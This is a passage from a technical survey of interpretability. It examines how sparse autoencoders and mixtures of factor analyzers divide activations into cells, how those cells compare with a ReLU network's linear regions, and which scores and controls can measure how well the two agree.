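This map is affine wherever $S$ stays the same, and its rank is at most the number of latents in $S$. It has the same formula as a ReLU network with one hidden layer, except that $P_S$ replaces $D_a$. The cells are convex with flat walls. A ReLU SAE is continuous across the walls because a latent's activation is zero at the point where it enters the code. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs are discontinuous there.

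The encoder of a ReLU SAE is an ordinary ReLU layer, so its cells form the power diagram described earlier. The same holds for JumpReLU after we lower every bias by $\tau$. TopK needs a separate result because it compares the latents with one another rather than with a fixed threshold.

### TopK cells as power diagrams

Budd and colleagues proved that the cells of a TopK SAE form a $K$th-order power diagram, and that every such diagram comes from some TopK encoder. The diagram is defined by $d$ weighted centroids. Each cell corresponds to a set $S$ of $K$ centroids and contains the points whose shifted distance to every member of $S$ is smaller than to any centroid outside $S$. When $K=1$, this is an ordinary power diagram.

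The translation is the same as for the pieces of a max-affine spline. If $w_i$ is the encoder row of latent $i$, its centroid and weight are

$$\mu_i=w_i,\qquad r_i=2b_i+\|w_i\|^2 .$$

The latents with the largest scores $w_i\cdot x+b_i$ again have the smallest shifted distances. In the other direction, $b_i=\tfrac12(r_i-\|\mu_i\|^2)$.

For a small case, we can give an SAE three latents and let two of them copy the units of the two-unit network, with scores $x+y-3$ and $x-y-1$. The third has the score $2-x$. With $K=1$ the cells are:

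| Latent | Encoder row and centroid | Bias | Weight | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,1)$ | −3 | −4 | $y>1,\ 2x+y>5$ |
| 2 | $(1,-1)$ | −1 | 0 | $y<1,\ 2x-y>3$ |
| 3 | $(-1,0)$ | 2 | 5 | $2x+y<5,\ 2x-y<3$ |

The three cells meet at $(2,1)$, where the network's two lines also cross. The wall between cells 1 and 2 runs through the middle of region 11, and the other two walls cut through regions 10 and 01. No wall of the SAE lies on a wall of the network, although the dictionary contains both of the network's units. A ReLU SAE with the same three latents would keep both network lines and add a third at $x=2$.

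In the example, the reconstruction jumps at $(4,1)$, where latents 1 and 2 both score 2. A small step up leaves only latent 1 in the code and a small step down leaves only latent 2, so the reconstruction switches from one dictionary direction to another.

For larger $K$, the cells also form an ordinary power diagram, in which the centroid of a cell is the average of the encoder rows of its $K$ latents. With $K=2$, the three centroids in the example are $(1,0)$, $(0,0.5)$ and $(0,-0.5)$. The latents therefore tie the cells together, and not every power diagram with the right number of cells can arise. Four latents with $K=2$ allow six pairs. But if activations lie on a line, the scores are four straight lines, and their top two can change at most three times. Such an SAE has at most four cells, while a free power diagram on the line can have six. (Budd and colleagues offer a different counterexample,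 with centroids at the corners of a regular hexagon. It fails, because those corners are the pairwise averages of an equilateral triangle's corners and its centre.)

SAEs of realistic size have an enormous number of possible cells. One TopK SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 latents and $K=64$, which allows about $10^{200}$ sets of active latents. They trained it on 500 million tokens, so most activations are probably the only ones in their cells. If so, almost any grouping of the activations is a union of cells, as with very small network regions.

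### The best piecewise-affine autoencoder

Budd and colleagues also worked out how accurate a piecewise-affine autoencoder can be when each cell has a map of its own. Suppose we divide the activations into cells $R_1,\dots,R_k$ and pay a price $\lambda$ for every coordinate that we use to describe a point. In cell $i$, with mean $\bar x_i$, the best reconstruction is

$$G(x)=\bar x_i+\sum_{\ell=1}^{K_i}\big(\xi_\ell^i\cdot(x-\bar x_i)\big)\,\xi_\ell^i ,$$

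where the $\xi_\ell^i$ are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the points in that cell. This is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, applied to each cell separately.

The offset has to map the cell's mean to itself, as in K-means. With no directions, the average squared error is the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues. Each eigenvector we add removes its eigenvalue from the error but adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so the best rank $K_i$ is the number of eigenvalues above $\lambda$. If $\lambda=1$, a cell with variances 4, 0.5 and 0.1 keeps one direction, while a cell with variances 4, 3 and 0.1 keeps two, so the rank follows the local dimension of the data. The theorem gives the best maps for any cells, but no formula for the best cells, which are those with the lowest total loss.

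K-means, SAEs and mixtures of local linear models can all be compared with this optimum:

| Method | What each cell has of its own | What the cells share |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | a centre | no directions |
| SAE | a selection of latents | one dictionary and one encoder |
| MFA | a centre and a subspace | the noise term |
| Best piecewise-affine autoencoder | a centre, a subspace and a rank | the price $\lambda$ |

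An MFA is close to the optimum in form, but its training maximises likelihood instead of minimising squared error. Shafran and colleagues also gave every component ten factors, regardless of the dimension of the data around it.

The cells of a mixture don't share a common set of coordinates. The first coordinate in one cell has no relation to the first coordinate in the next, so a reader has to interpret every subspace separately. An SAE reuses its directions across cells. With 80 latents and $K=3$, it can cover up to 82,160 cells, for which separate local PCAs would need 246,480 directions. A researcher can try to give each of the 80 directions a single meaning that holds everywhere. This reuse makes the SAE less accurate, because few cells will have their own principal components among the available directions.

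That loss of accuracy follows from the theorem only if both autoencoders have the same cells and the same ranks. A mixture with a few thousand components has far fewer cells than an SAE, and the theorem does not predict which of the two will reconstruct activations better. (In Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, the SAEs did.)

Budd and colleagues illustrated the scale with 100 points in the plane. Forty lay near a horizontal line, thirty in a dense square and thirty along a diagonal. They trained TopK SAEs with 80 latents, either one or three of them active, and compared these with K-means on three clusters and with K-means plus one principal component per cluster. The SAE's error was lower than that of K-means and higher than that of K-means with PCA. This example only illustrates the theory. Two of the three clusters were nearly straight lines, which suits a single principal component,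 and the SAE could form many more cells than the other methods.

### What an encoder presupposes about concepts

The position of the cells also limits which concepts a single latent can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent's receptive field as the set of activations that turn it on, and shows that this field is a union of the SAE's cells. The field is a half-space for ReLU and JumpReLU. For a TopK SAE without encoder biases, it is a union of pyramids that open outwards from one point, because only the activation's direction determines which latents are active. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a separate account of the work, describes different SAE architectures as different partitions of the representation space.

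A latent can respond to one concept and no other only if the concept fits a region shape that the SAE's encoder can produce. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs therefore assume that a hyperplane can separate each concept from the rest. TopK SAEs assume that concepts differ in angle and, since $K$ is fixed, that they all need the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the assumption about separation on six round clusters in the plane, spaced 60 degrees apart, with distances from the origin alternating between 1 and 3. A half-plane can isolate any of the outer clusters. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane that contains the centre of an inner cluster also contains the centre of at least one outer cluster. The researchers scored latents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on an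 outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. A half-plane that contains the target and two other clusters of equal size would also score 0.5.

Another experiment used five clusters whose dimensions ranged from 6 to 126. A TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $K$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active latents to some extent.

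Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder called SpaDE, which measures squared distances from the activation to learned prototypes and converts them into a few non-negative coefficients that add up to one. The encoder is still exactly piecewise affine, because the squared length of $x$ cancels when it compares distances. Its receptive fields are unions of polytopes around the prototypes, and its best latents scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. Having localised patches instead of half-spaces makes the SAE more like a mixture. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the SpaDE that Bhalla and colleagues trained explained about 62 percent of the variance, while their direction-based SAEs explained at least 84 percent.

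### How SAE features cover curved sets

A division into cells is most visible on a curved set of activations, such as the circle of weekdays. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent such a set. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the set, and their directions span the space that contains it. In "shattering", separate latents cover separate stretches of the set. "Dilution" lies between the two, with many redundant latents whose stretches overlap. Counting only these latents, a captured set lies in one cell, while a shattered or diluted set runs through many.

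Which of these occurs depends partly on the SAE's settings. Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations by adding up points from a few of 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on these activations. With the same shapes throughout, capture was best at about $K=4$, while smaller values led to shattering and larger ones to dilution.

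Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports dilution across five SAE architectures on Llama-3.1-8B. As more of the best latents were included, the variance they explained kept growing well past the number of dimensions that each set occupies. The reconstructions approximated the curves with straight segments. For temperature, one latent fired at the cold end and another at the hot end. A latent can also fire on several separate stretches of a curve. Some latents for years fired once every ten years, following the last digit. A half-space can produce this pattern because a flat boundary can cut a helix many times.

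Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, which has to track how many characters it has put on a line. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95 percent of its variance. Ten features cover the curve, with two or three active at a time, and each later feature covers a wider range of counts. The reconstruction from these features follows the curve closely but has mild kinks near the feature directions. The averages themselves show no corners at those counts, so the kinks come from the dictionary.

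Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied four quantities, including bracket depth and indentation, in three open models. They found that features tiled a curve only when the model could compute the quantity locally from token identity. Quantities that required information from several positions, or from meaning, had representations with more dimensions or no coherent shape.

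The number of tiles can also depend on how many latents the SAE has. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided it into progressively shorter overlapping arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly because shorter arcs allow sparser codes. If the gain from each additional tile shrinks more slowly than the frequency of the next unlearned feature, an SAE reduces its loss more by adding tiles than by learning new features. In a simulation with one common curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. When the points' distance from the origin also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case describes real activations.

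### A shared ReLU is not a shared division

Using ReLU does not by itself make an SAE's cells likely to match the network's regions. ReLU makes the cells' walls flat, but the weights and biases determine where the walls are. A wall of a ReLU SAE coincides with a wall of the network's next layer if an encoder row is a multiple of some unit's weight vector and the bias matches. Ordinary SAE training has no term that favours this. The training depends only on the recorded activations, as fitting a mixture does, so changing the later layers would change the downstream regions but not the SAE. Walker and colleagues instead train SAEs on region centroids, which carry information about the network's maps.

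The upstream regions do influence the activations, and an SAE can match them in a favourable case. In the two-unit network, the outputs $(h_1,h_2)$ can lie inside the positive quadrant, on either of its two edges, or at the origin. A ReLU SAE with one latent along each axis and no biases has a different set of active latents on each of these four pieces, so its cells reproduce the four activation patterns exactly. This works because we record the activations immediately after the ReLU, where each axis belongs to one unit. Bhalla and colleagues instead recorded theirs from Llama's residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, where the axes don't correspond to individual units.

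Nor do SAE cells require a network at all. Michaud and colleagues drew their circle from a formula, and the SAEs divided it anyway.

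## Why a fitted mixture can miss the regions, and how to measure agreement

A researcher can fit a mixture, like an SAE, to any set of points, whether or not a network produced them. If the components match a network's linear regions, something must have caused the match. There are several reasons to expect a mismatch, though some are weaker than they look. The most serious is that a network has so many regions, which also makes it easy to find agreement where there is none.

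### The fit does not depend on the later layers

Shafran and colleagues fit their MFAs to the recorded activations alone, without using the later weights that determine the downstream regions. In the small network from the first section, changing the second-layer unit's bias from −1 to −3 moves the downstream boundary from $h_1+h_2=1$ to $h_1+h_2=3$. This doesn't change the activations, so the likelihood, components and responsibilities also stay the same.

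Any agreement with downstream regions must therefore come from training, which adjusts the earlier and later layers together. The gradient for an early weight passes through the later layers, so the later regions influence where activations end up. But the loss rewards correct outputs and has no term for gaps between activations along the region boundaries, so only experiments can show whether such gaps form anyway. One experiment is to keep the activations and the mixture, replace the later weights with random ones, and recompute the regions. If the agreement is as good as before, training did not cause it.

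Agreement with upstream regions looks more likely, because the upstream layers produce the activations, but inputs from different upstream regions can produce the same activation. For example, suppose two ReLU units have weighted sums $x$ and $-x$, and the next layer adds their outputs to get $|x|$. The inputs 2 and −2 lie in different upstream regions but both produce the activation 2, so no method that uses only the activation can tell them apart.

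The mixture can also change while the regions stay the same. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, every input keeps its activation pattern and its output, but the layer's activations stretch tenfold along one axis. K-means relies on distances, so it may now group the activations differently. The best-fitting MFA would keep the same grouping, because its loadings and noise can stretch by the same factor. In practice, the MFA's grouping could still change, because Shafran and colleagues start from K-means centroids and training may then settle on a different solution.

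### Curved borders

The curved borders between components with different covariances have odd results even in one dimension. Take a narrow component with mean 0 and variance 1 and a wide one with mean 3 and variance 4, with equal mixture weights. Their densities are equal where

$$\frac{x^2}{2}=\frac{(x-3)^2}{8}+\ln 2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad 3x^2+6x-9-8\ln 2=0 .$$

The solutions are $x\approx-3.42$ and $x\approx1.42$. The narrow component is the more probable source between these points and the wide component is outside them, including in the left tail, which is more than six units from the wide component's mean.

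No single region can have that shape, because regions are convex and a convex set on a line is an interval. The wide component is at best a union of two or more regions.

This has little practical effect here, because only about one activation in 2,000 falls in the left tail. In many dimensions the effect can be much larger. Suppose two round Gaussians in 4,096 dimensions have the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2. Almost all points from the first lie about 64 units from the centre, and almost all points from the second lie about 128 units away. The border between them is a sphere of radius 87, which separates them almost perfectly. A single flat boundary separates them poorly. If it leaves 99.9 percent of the first Gaussian's points on one side, about 94 percent of the second's are on that side too. A ReLU layer would need a great many units to enclose the first Gaussian's points.

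Shafran and colleagues' MFAs are less flexible than this pair of Gaussians. All their components share the same noise term, so their covariances differ only through each component's ten loadings. The border between two components can therefore curve in at most 20 of Llama's 4,096 directions and is flat in the rest. But those 20 directions come from the loadings, which describe the variation that the mixture treats as structured.

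A mixture component with a curved boundary cannot exactly match a single region, but it can approximately match a union of many regions, because enough small regions together can approximate any curved surface.

### Far more regions than components

For a single layer, the number of regions has a formula. If $m$ hyperplanes are in general position in $n$ dimensions, as randomly chosen ones are, they cut the space into

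$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i}$$

regions. This is $2^m$ when $m\le n$ and roughly $m^n/n!$ when $m$ is much larger than $n$.

Deeper networks could in principle have far more regions, because the largest possible number grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that typical networks come nowhere near that maximum. Let $M$ be the number of ReLU units in all layers and $C$ a sufficiently large cube in the input space. For a network with random weights and biases, they proved that

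$$\frac{\mathbb E[\text{number of regions that meet } C]}{\mathrm{vol}(C)}\;\le\;\begin{cases}(TM)^{n}/n! & \text{if } M\ge n,\\[2pt] 2^{M} & \text{if } M\le n.\end{cases}$$

The theorem assumes that the weights and biases have continuous distributions, that the gradients of individual units are not too large on average, and that the biases don't concentrate too strongly around any value. The constant $T$ depends on the last two conditions, and the number of layers appears nowhere else in the bound.

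A network with three layers of 32 units should have only about $96^2/2=4608$ regions in the plane, and Hanin and Rolnick counted about that many before training. They trained such networks to memorise random labels for random points, a task where more regions should help. The number of regions grew by at most a small factor.

The bound is small compared with the theoretical maximum but still very large, because the input dimension $n$ is in the exponent and is in the thousands for a language model's activations. For 16,384 ReLU units that take a 4,096-dimensional activation as input, the single-layer formula gives a number of regions that is about 4,000 digits long. The largest mixtures that Shafran and colleagues fitted have 32,000 components.

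Most of those regions never contain an activation, so the relevant number is how many regions one component overlaps. This depends on how many units switch within the component and how many dimensions its activations occupy. If 100 units switch and the activations vary along one line, the component overlaps at most 101 regions. Shafran and colleagues' components have ten factors, and in ten dimensions the same 100 units can produce about $2\times10^{13}$ regions.

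Each region also has many neighbours. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved that regions in $n$ dimensions have at most $2n$ neighbours on average, and that the average approaches this limit as the network grows. In 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 8,000. A component that is a union of regions must include some of these neighbours and exclude others, so there are far more possible unions than fitting a mixture could test.

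Checking the match by listing all the regions is infeasible. Stargalla and colleagues proved that with three or more hidden layers, even roughly estimating the number of regions is computationally intractable in general, if regions are defined by the function the network computes. They translate a logical formula with $n$ variables into a network. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the network outputs zero everywhere and has one region. Otherwise, it has at least $2^n+1$ regions. Any efficient estimate that could tell these two cases apart would solve the satisfiability problem, which computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. This is a worst case, and the regions of trained networks may be easier to count. A comparison with a mixture doesn't need the total, because a single forward pass gives the pattern for any recorded activation, and the comparison can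 use those patterns alone.

### Different patterns with the same function

Suppose the small network's output is $\max(0,v)$, where $v=h_1+h_2-1$. It has seven regions if we define them by activation pattern. If we define them by function, there are only four:

| Where | Number of patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ on, both first-layer units on | 1 | $2x-5$ |
| $v$ on, only the first unit on | 1 | $x+y-4$ |
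| $v$ on, only the second unit on | 1 | $x-y-2$ |
| $v$ off | 4 | $0$ |

A mixture component that covers exactly the inputs with zero output would match one region if regions are defined by the function, but a union of four if they are defined by activation pattern. Whether we call this exact agreement or the weaker kind therefore depends only on the definition. Such choices have caused errors before. For example, Stargalla and colleagues found that a published counting algorithm does not count the type of region its author had defined.

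In the example, the patterns merge because a whole layer is off, so the first layer's state no longer affects the output. Hanin and Rolnick proved that this is almost the only way patterns can merge. If two patterns each have at least one active unit in every layer, the network's gradient differs between them for all weights except a set of measure zero. A whole layer is rarely off in a wide network, so exact duplicates should be rare too.

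Neighboring regions with nearly identical affine maps are a bigger problem. A unit with very small outgoing weights still adds a boundary between activation patterns, although the local affine map hardly changes across it. Comparing patterns gives this boundary the same weight as one where the map changes sharply. If a mixture component misses thousands of these minor boundaries but follows the few where the map changes substantially, a comparison of patterns could rate it poorly while a comparison of maps would rate it well. A fair test should therefore include both comparisons.

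### Scores for comparing two partitions

Each recorded activation has a most probable component and an activation pattern. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of activations whose most probable component is $i$ and whose pattern is $j$, let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the totals for each component and each pattern, and let $N$ be the number of activations. All the usual scores for comparing components with patterns are functions of these counts.

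Conditional entropy measures how uncertain one label remains after we learn the other. For the component given the pattern, it is

$$H(\text{component}\mid\text{pattern})=-\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log_2\frac{n_{ij}}{b_j}.$$

The conditional entropy $H(\text{component}\mid\text{pattern})$ is zero if all activations with the same pattern belong to the same component. In that case, each component is a union of regions, at least on the sampled activations. The reverse, $H(\text{pattern}\mid\text{component})$, is zero if each component lies inside one region. An exact match requires both to be zero.

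Mutual information is the amount by which the pattern reduces uncertainty about the component:

$$I=H(\text{component})-H(\text{component}\mid\text{pattern}).$$

Dividing the mutual information by the average of the two partitions' entropies gives a score between 0 and 1. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) points out that this normalised score is unsuitable for comparing partitions, because unrelated partitions don't score zero and their score depends on how many groups they have. In the extreme case where both partitions put each of the $N$ points in its own group, the mutual information reaches its maximum of $\log N$ (*FastAMI*, 2023).

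The standard remedy is to subtract the value expected by chance:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{expected score}}{\text{maximum score}-\text{expected score}}.$$

The expected score is usually the average over all random reassignments of the labels that keep every group the same size. When the score is mutual information and the maximum is the average of the two partitions' entropies, the result is adjusted mutual information (AMI). AMI is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones.

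The adjusted Rand index (ARI) applies the same correction to pairs of activations. Let $P=\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}$ be the number of pairs that have both the same component and the same pattern. Let $P_c=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}$ and $P_p=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}$ be the numbers of pairs with the same component and with the same pattern. The expected value of $P$ is $E=P_cP_p/\binom N2$, and

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{P-E}{\tfrac12(P_c+P_p)-E}.$$

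Romano and colleagues recommend the ARI when the reference partition has large groups of equal size, and the AMI when the groups are unbalanced and some are small. Activation patterns produce unbalanced groups, some of them small, so the recommended measure here would be the AMI.

Both scores fall short of 1 when components are perfect unions of regions, because the two partitions are then not identical. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, describe a "hierarchical" ARI that avoids this. It replaces the average of $P_c$ and $P_p$ in the denominator with the smaller of the two, and it equals 1 exactly when one partition is a function of the other. If there are fewer same-pattern pairs than same-component pairs, as there normally will be, the formula simplifies to

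$$\frac{P/P_p-p_c}{1-p_c},\qquad p_c=P_c\Big/\tbinom N2 .$$

This is the fraction of same-pattern pairs that also have the same component, corrected for $p_c$, the fraction of all pairs that have the same component.

### Eight activations

Suppose a mixture assigns four of eight recorded activations to component A and the other four to component B. If every activation has a different pattern, each pattern occurs in only one component, so the patterns predict the components perfectly, and the conditional entropy of the component given the pattern is zero. This is true for all 70 ways to assign four activations to each component, so perfect prediction here is no evidence of agreement.

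Suppose instead that the patterns repeat, with two activations in each of four patterns, and that each pattern lies inside one component. Only 6 of the 70 possible labellings keep all four pairs together, so a random labelling would do so about 9 percent of the time. The table below also includes the opposite case, in which every pattern has one activation in A and one in B.

| Patterns | Entropy of component given pattern | Normalised mutual information | AMI | ARI | Hierarchical ARI |
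|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, all different | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| Four, each inside a component | 0 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Four, each split between components | 1 bit | 0 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.75 |

The adjusted scores are correctly zero when all the patterns differ. But such a sample contains no evidence about whether the components match the regions, so a zero in that row doesn't mean that they disagree. The hierarchical ARI becomes 0/0 in this case, which Lippitt and colleagues set to zero by convention.

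Recorded activations from real networks are often close to the first row. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) found in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* that hardly any images of handwritten digits shared a region. The score then depends entirely on the few pairs that do share a region. These pairs are likely to be near-copies, such as the same word in almost the same context, which nearly any clustering method would group together.

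Using only some of the units makes patterns repeat more often. Ten units can produce no more than 1,024 patterns, so a large sample will contain most of the common ones many times. The result then depends on which units are used, so a researcher should choose them before looking at the components. Another option is to compare patterns by Hamming distance, the number of units in which they differ. This measure treats two patterns that differ in one unit as nearly the same, whereas the scores above treat them as unrelated.

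### Variation of the local maps

The scores above all use patterns. We can also compare components with the function itself by measuring how much the local affine map varies within each component. Sattelberg and colleagues treat each row of a region's matrix, with its offset, as a point in a separate space, and cluster these points. In their experiments, replacing the maps with a smaller number of cluster representatives preserved much of a network's accuracy. Many regions therefore have similar maps, as they must if components are to be unions of similar regions.

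For a mixture, the clusters come from the activations, and the question is how well they sort the maps. Let $J_t$ be the Jacobian at activation $t$, $\bar J_k$ the average over component $k$, which contains $N_k$ activations, and $\bar J$ the overall average. The total variation then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_t\|J_t-\bar J\|_F^2=\underbrace{\sum_k\sum_{t\in k}\|J_t-\bar J_k\|_F^2}_{\text{within components}}+\underbrace{\sum_k N_k\|\bar J_k-\bar J\|_F^2}_{\text{between components}} .$$

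The share between components is 1 if the matrix is constant within each of them, and 0 if all components have the same average. (We can add the offset, but its size depends on where we place the origin.)

For example, a mixture might split eight inputs to the small network with output $\max(0,v)$ into two components. Component A has two inputs where the gradient is $(2,0)$ and two where it is $(1,1)$. Component B has four inputs where the output is constant, so the gradient is $(0,0)$. The gradient's variation is 2 within A, 0 within B and 5 between the components, so the components account for 5/7 of the total, or 71 percent.

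This share also needs a correction for chance. With $K$ components and $N$ activations, random labels account for $(K-1)/(N-1)$ of the variation on average. That is 14 percent in the example, and 32 percent with 32,000 components and a test set of 100,000 activations.

Unlike the pattern scores, this measure still works when no two activations share a region. A Jacobian from one 4,096-dimensional layer to another has 16.8 million entries, but the computation is manageable because multiplying every Jacobian by the same few random vectors preserves the squared differences between them on average. However, nearby activations tend to have similar maps, so any method that groups nearby activations will score above chance, even if its borders are unrelated to the regions.

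### Controls for a fair test

Research on SAEs shows that a score can mislead without a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models while freezing some of the weights at random values or keeping them near their random starting point. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding single latents that identify a concept (0.69 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE types explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. A score for agreement with regions could mislead in the same way, so it needs comparisons that each rule out one possible explanation for a high score.

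**Shuffled labels.** Randomly shuffling the component labels, while keeping the component sizes fixed, shows how much agreement comes from the number and sizes of the groups alone. The AMI and ARI already correct for this, but the conditional entropy and the variance share don't. The control is weak because shuffling also destroys all the geometry, so a mixture could beat it just by grouping nearby activations.

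A stronger comparison is K-means on the same activations with the same number of clusters. Like an MFA, K-means groups nearby activations, but it has no local subspaces or differing covariances. Shafran and colleagues initialize their mixtures from K-means centroids, so some of an MFA's agreement with the regions could come from that initialization. Only the improvement over K-means is evidence that the local subspaces help. K-means could even match the regions better than the MFA, because its cells, like the regions, are convex and have flat walls. The number of clusters has to match because, as *FastAMI* notes, the AMI favours partitions with more clusters when several are compared with one fixed reference.

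An untrained network with random weights already produces activation patterns that follow the geometry of the data. *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations* (2011) studies how closely the share of random hyperplanes that separate two points matches the distance between them. For hyperplanes through the origin, the expected share is the angle between the points divided by 180 degrees. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) includes a proof that the patterns preserve this angle up to a small additive error. Two activations 30 degrees apart would differ in about 167 of 1,000 random units, and two at right angles in about 500. If a mixture's components are tight clusters in different directions, patterns will therefore be more similar within a component than between components, even without training.

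For downstream regions, the cleanest control keeps the trained activations and their mixture and randomises only the later layers. For upstream regions, the control has to randomise the layers before the activations as well, and use a newly fitted mixture. The random weights and biases should have the same scale as the trained ones. Otherwise many units may never switch, which makes the patterns coarser. Hanin and Rolnick's finding that training barely changes the number of regions suggests the comparison is otherwise fair, at least for small networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and found that in many settings, SAEs trained on randomised transformers scored about as well on automated interpretability and reconstruction as those trained on the real ones.

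We can also use the result for random hyperplanes to test the borders more directly. We count the units that differ between two activations, using pairs separated by the same angle, some within one component and some split between neighbouring components. In a layer of random units without biases, both kinds of pair should differ in the same number of units on average. If the pairs that cross a component border differ in more units in the trained network, region boundaries are denser there than elsewhere.

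Researchers should fit the mixture, and any rule that predicts components from patterns, on one set of texts and compute the scores on another. In the eight-point example, a lookup table scores perfectly on the activations used to build it, but a table built from seven has no entry for the eighth. A rule that chooses the component with the most similar pattern can make a prediction for a new activation, so its accuracy on held-out data is a meaningful test. The split should be between documents, because activations from the same passage can be so similar that a held-out one nearly duplicates one in the training set.

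## Activation patterns and region boundaries in trained networks

Most measurements on trained networks compare activation patterns with class labels rather than mixture components. These comparisons are still a useful starting point because any reasonable clustering of a classifier's activations should roughly recover the classes. If a network's regions were unrelated to its classes, they would be unlikely to match finer components either.

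### One pattern per image

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured how often inputs share a region. If $n$ inputs fall into $m$ regions, their redundancy ratio is

$$\frac{n-m}{n}.$$

The ratio is zero if every input has a region to itself, and close to one if the inputs crowd into a few regions.

They trained classifiers on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The classifiers were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, and standard convolutional networks of the time. The ratio was near zero for almost all of them. The main exceptions were very narrow networks. Three ReLU units can produce only eight patterns, so an MLP with one hidden layer of three units has a ratio near one on MNIST.

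An MLP with random weights also gave almost every digit its own pattern, so training doesn't cause this uniqueness. Random hyperplanes already cut the space finely enough to separate the images.

Random inputs, by contrast, had a ratio above 0.8. He and colleagues concluded that unique patterns are specific to the kind of data a network was trained on. However, they drew the random inputs from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, which they considered comparable in scale to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. In 784 dimensions, nearly every point in such a ball has a length close to 1, while a typical MNIST image has a length of about 9. The random inputs were therefore only about 1.4 apart, compared with about 10 for two digits. Points that close together would share regions more often in almost any network.

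A near-zero ratio is mainly an obstacle to comparing the regions with mixtures, because any grouping of the inputs then counts as a union of regions.

### Clusters of patterns

Unique patterns can still be similar to one another. He and colleagues ran K-means with ten clusters on the MNIST patterns, then matched the clusters to digits and kept the best accuracy. They also tried nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an input the most common label among the patterns most similar to its own.

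| Network | K-means | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 99.95% | 99.33% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.66% | 99.49% |
| ResNet-18 | 98.96% | 99.32% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 98.31% | 99.24% |
| DenseNet-28 | 69.87% | 98.59% |

In four of the five networks, K-means recovered the digits almost perfectly without using the labels. In DenseNet-28, the ten clusters did not match the ten digits, although the nearest-neighbour score shows that images with similar patterns still nearly always showed the same digit. Patterns can therefore contain information about the class even when a standard clustering method does not group them by class.

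Unlike uniqueness, this grouping by class comes from training. In untrained networks, the patterns predicted the class poorly. The grouping also depends on the layer. In MLPs with five hidden layers trained on CIFAR10, the first layer's patterns were almost all unique but predicted the class badly. In later layers, more images shared a pattern and the predictions improved, until the last layer's patterns alone predicted the class about as well as those of the whole network. We would expect this from a classifier, because its last layers have to bring images of the same class together.

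He et al. clustered activation patterns but not the activations themselves, so their accuracies don't show whether a mixture fitted to activations would find the same groups. A year later, Black et al. clustered both in GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer language model. The model's activation function is smooth, so its activation patterns correspond to linear regions only approximately.

They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and can leave scattered points unassigned. Each point was a token in a sample of text. In one set of runs, they computed the distance between tokens from the raw values of a layer's units. In the other, they used the Hamming distance between activation patterns, usually over several layers up to the output.

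Both kinds of clusters looked coherent. Some clusters of raw values contained a particular token, and others, mostly in later layers, contained a concept such as an emotional state. The pattern clusters included one for "http" and "https", one for ways of referring to patients in medical trials, one for decimal points and one for spans of time. Black and colleagues found it mildly surprising that patterns worked at all, since a pattern discards the size of every unit's response. They reason that each pattern still confines the activation to a small part of the space.

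They present these clusters as examples and give no score for the overlap between the two clusterings. Two coherent clusterings can still disagree. For example, one might group "March" with the other months, while the other groups it with capitalised words at the start of a sentence. Random units would also produce some resemblance between the clusterings, because their patterns already follow the geometry of the data. The clustering runs did not include an untrained network for comparison.

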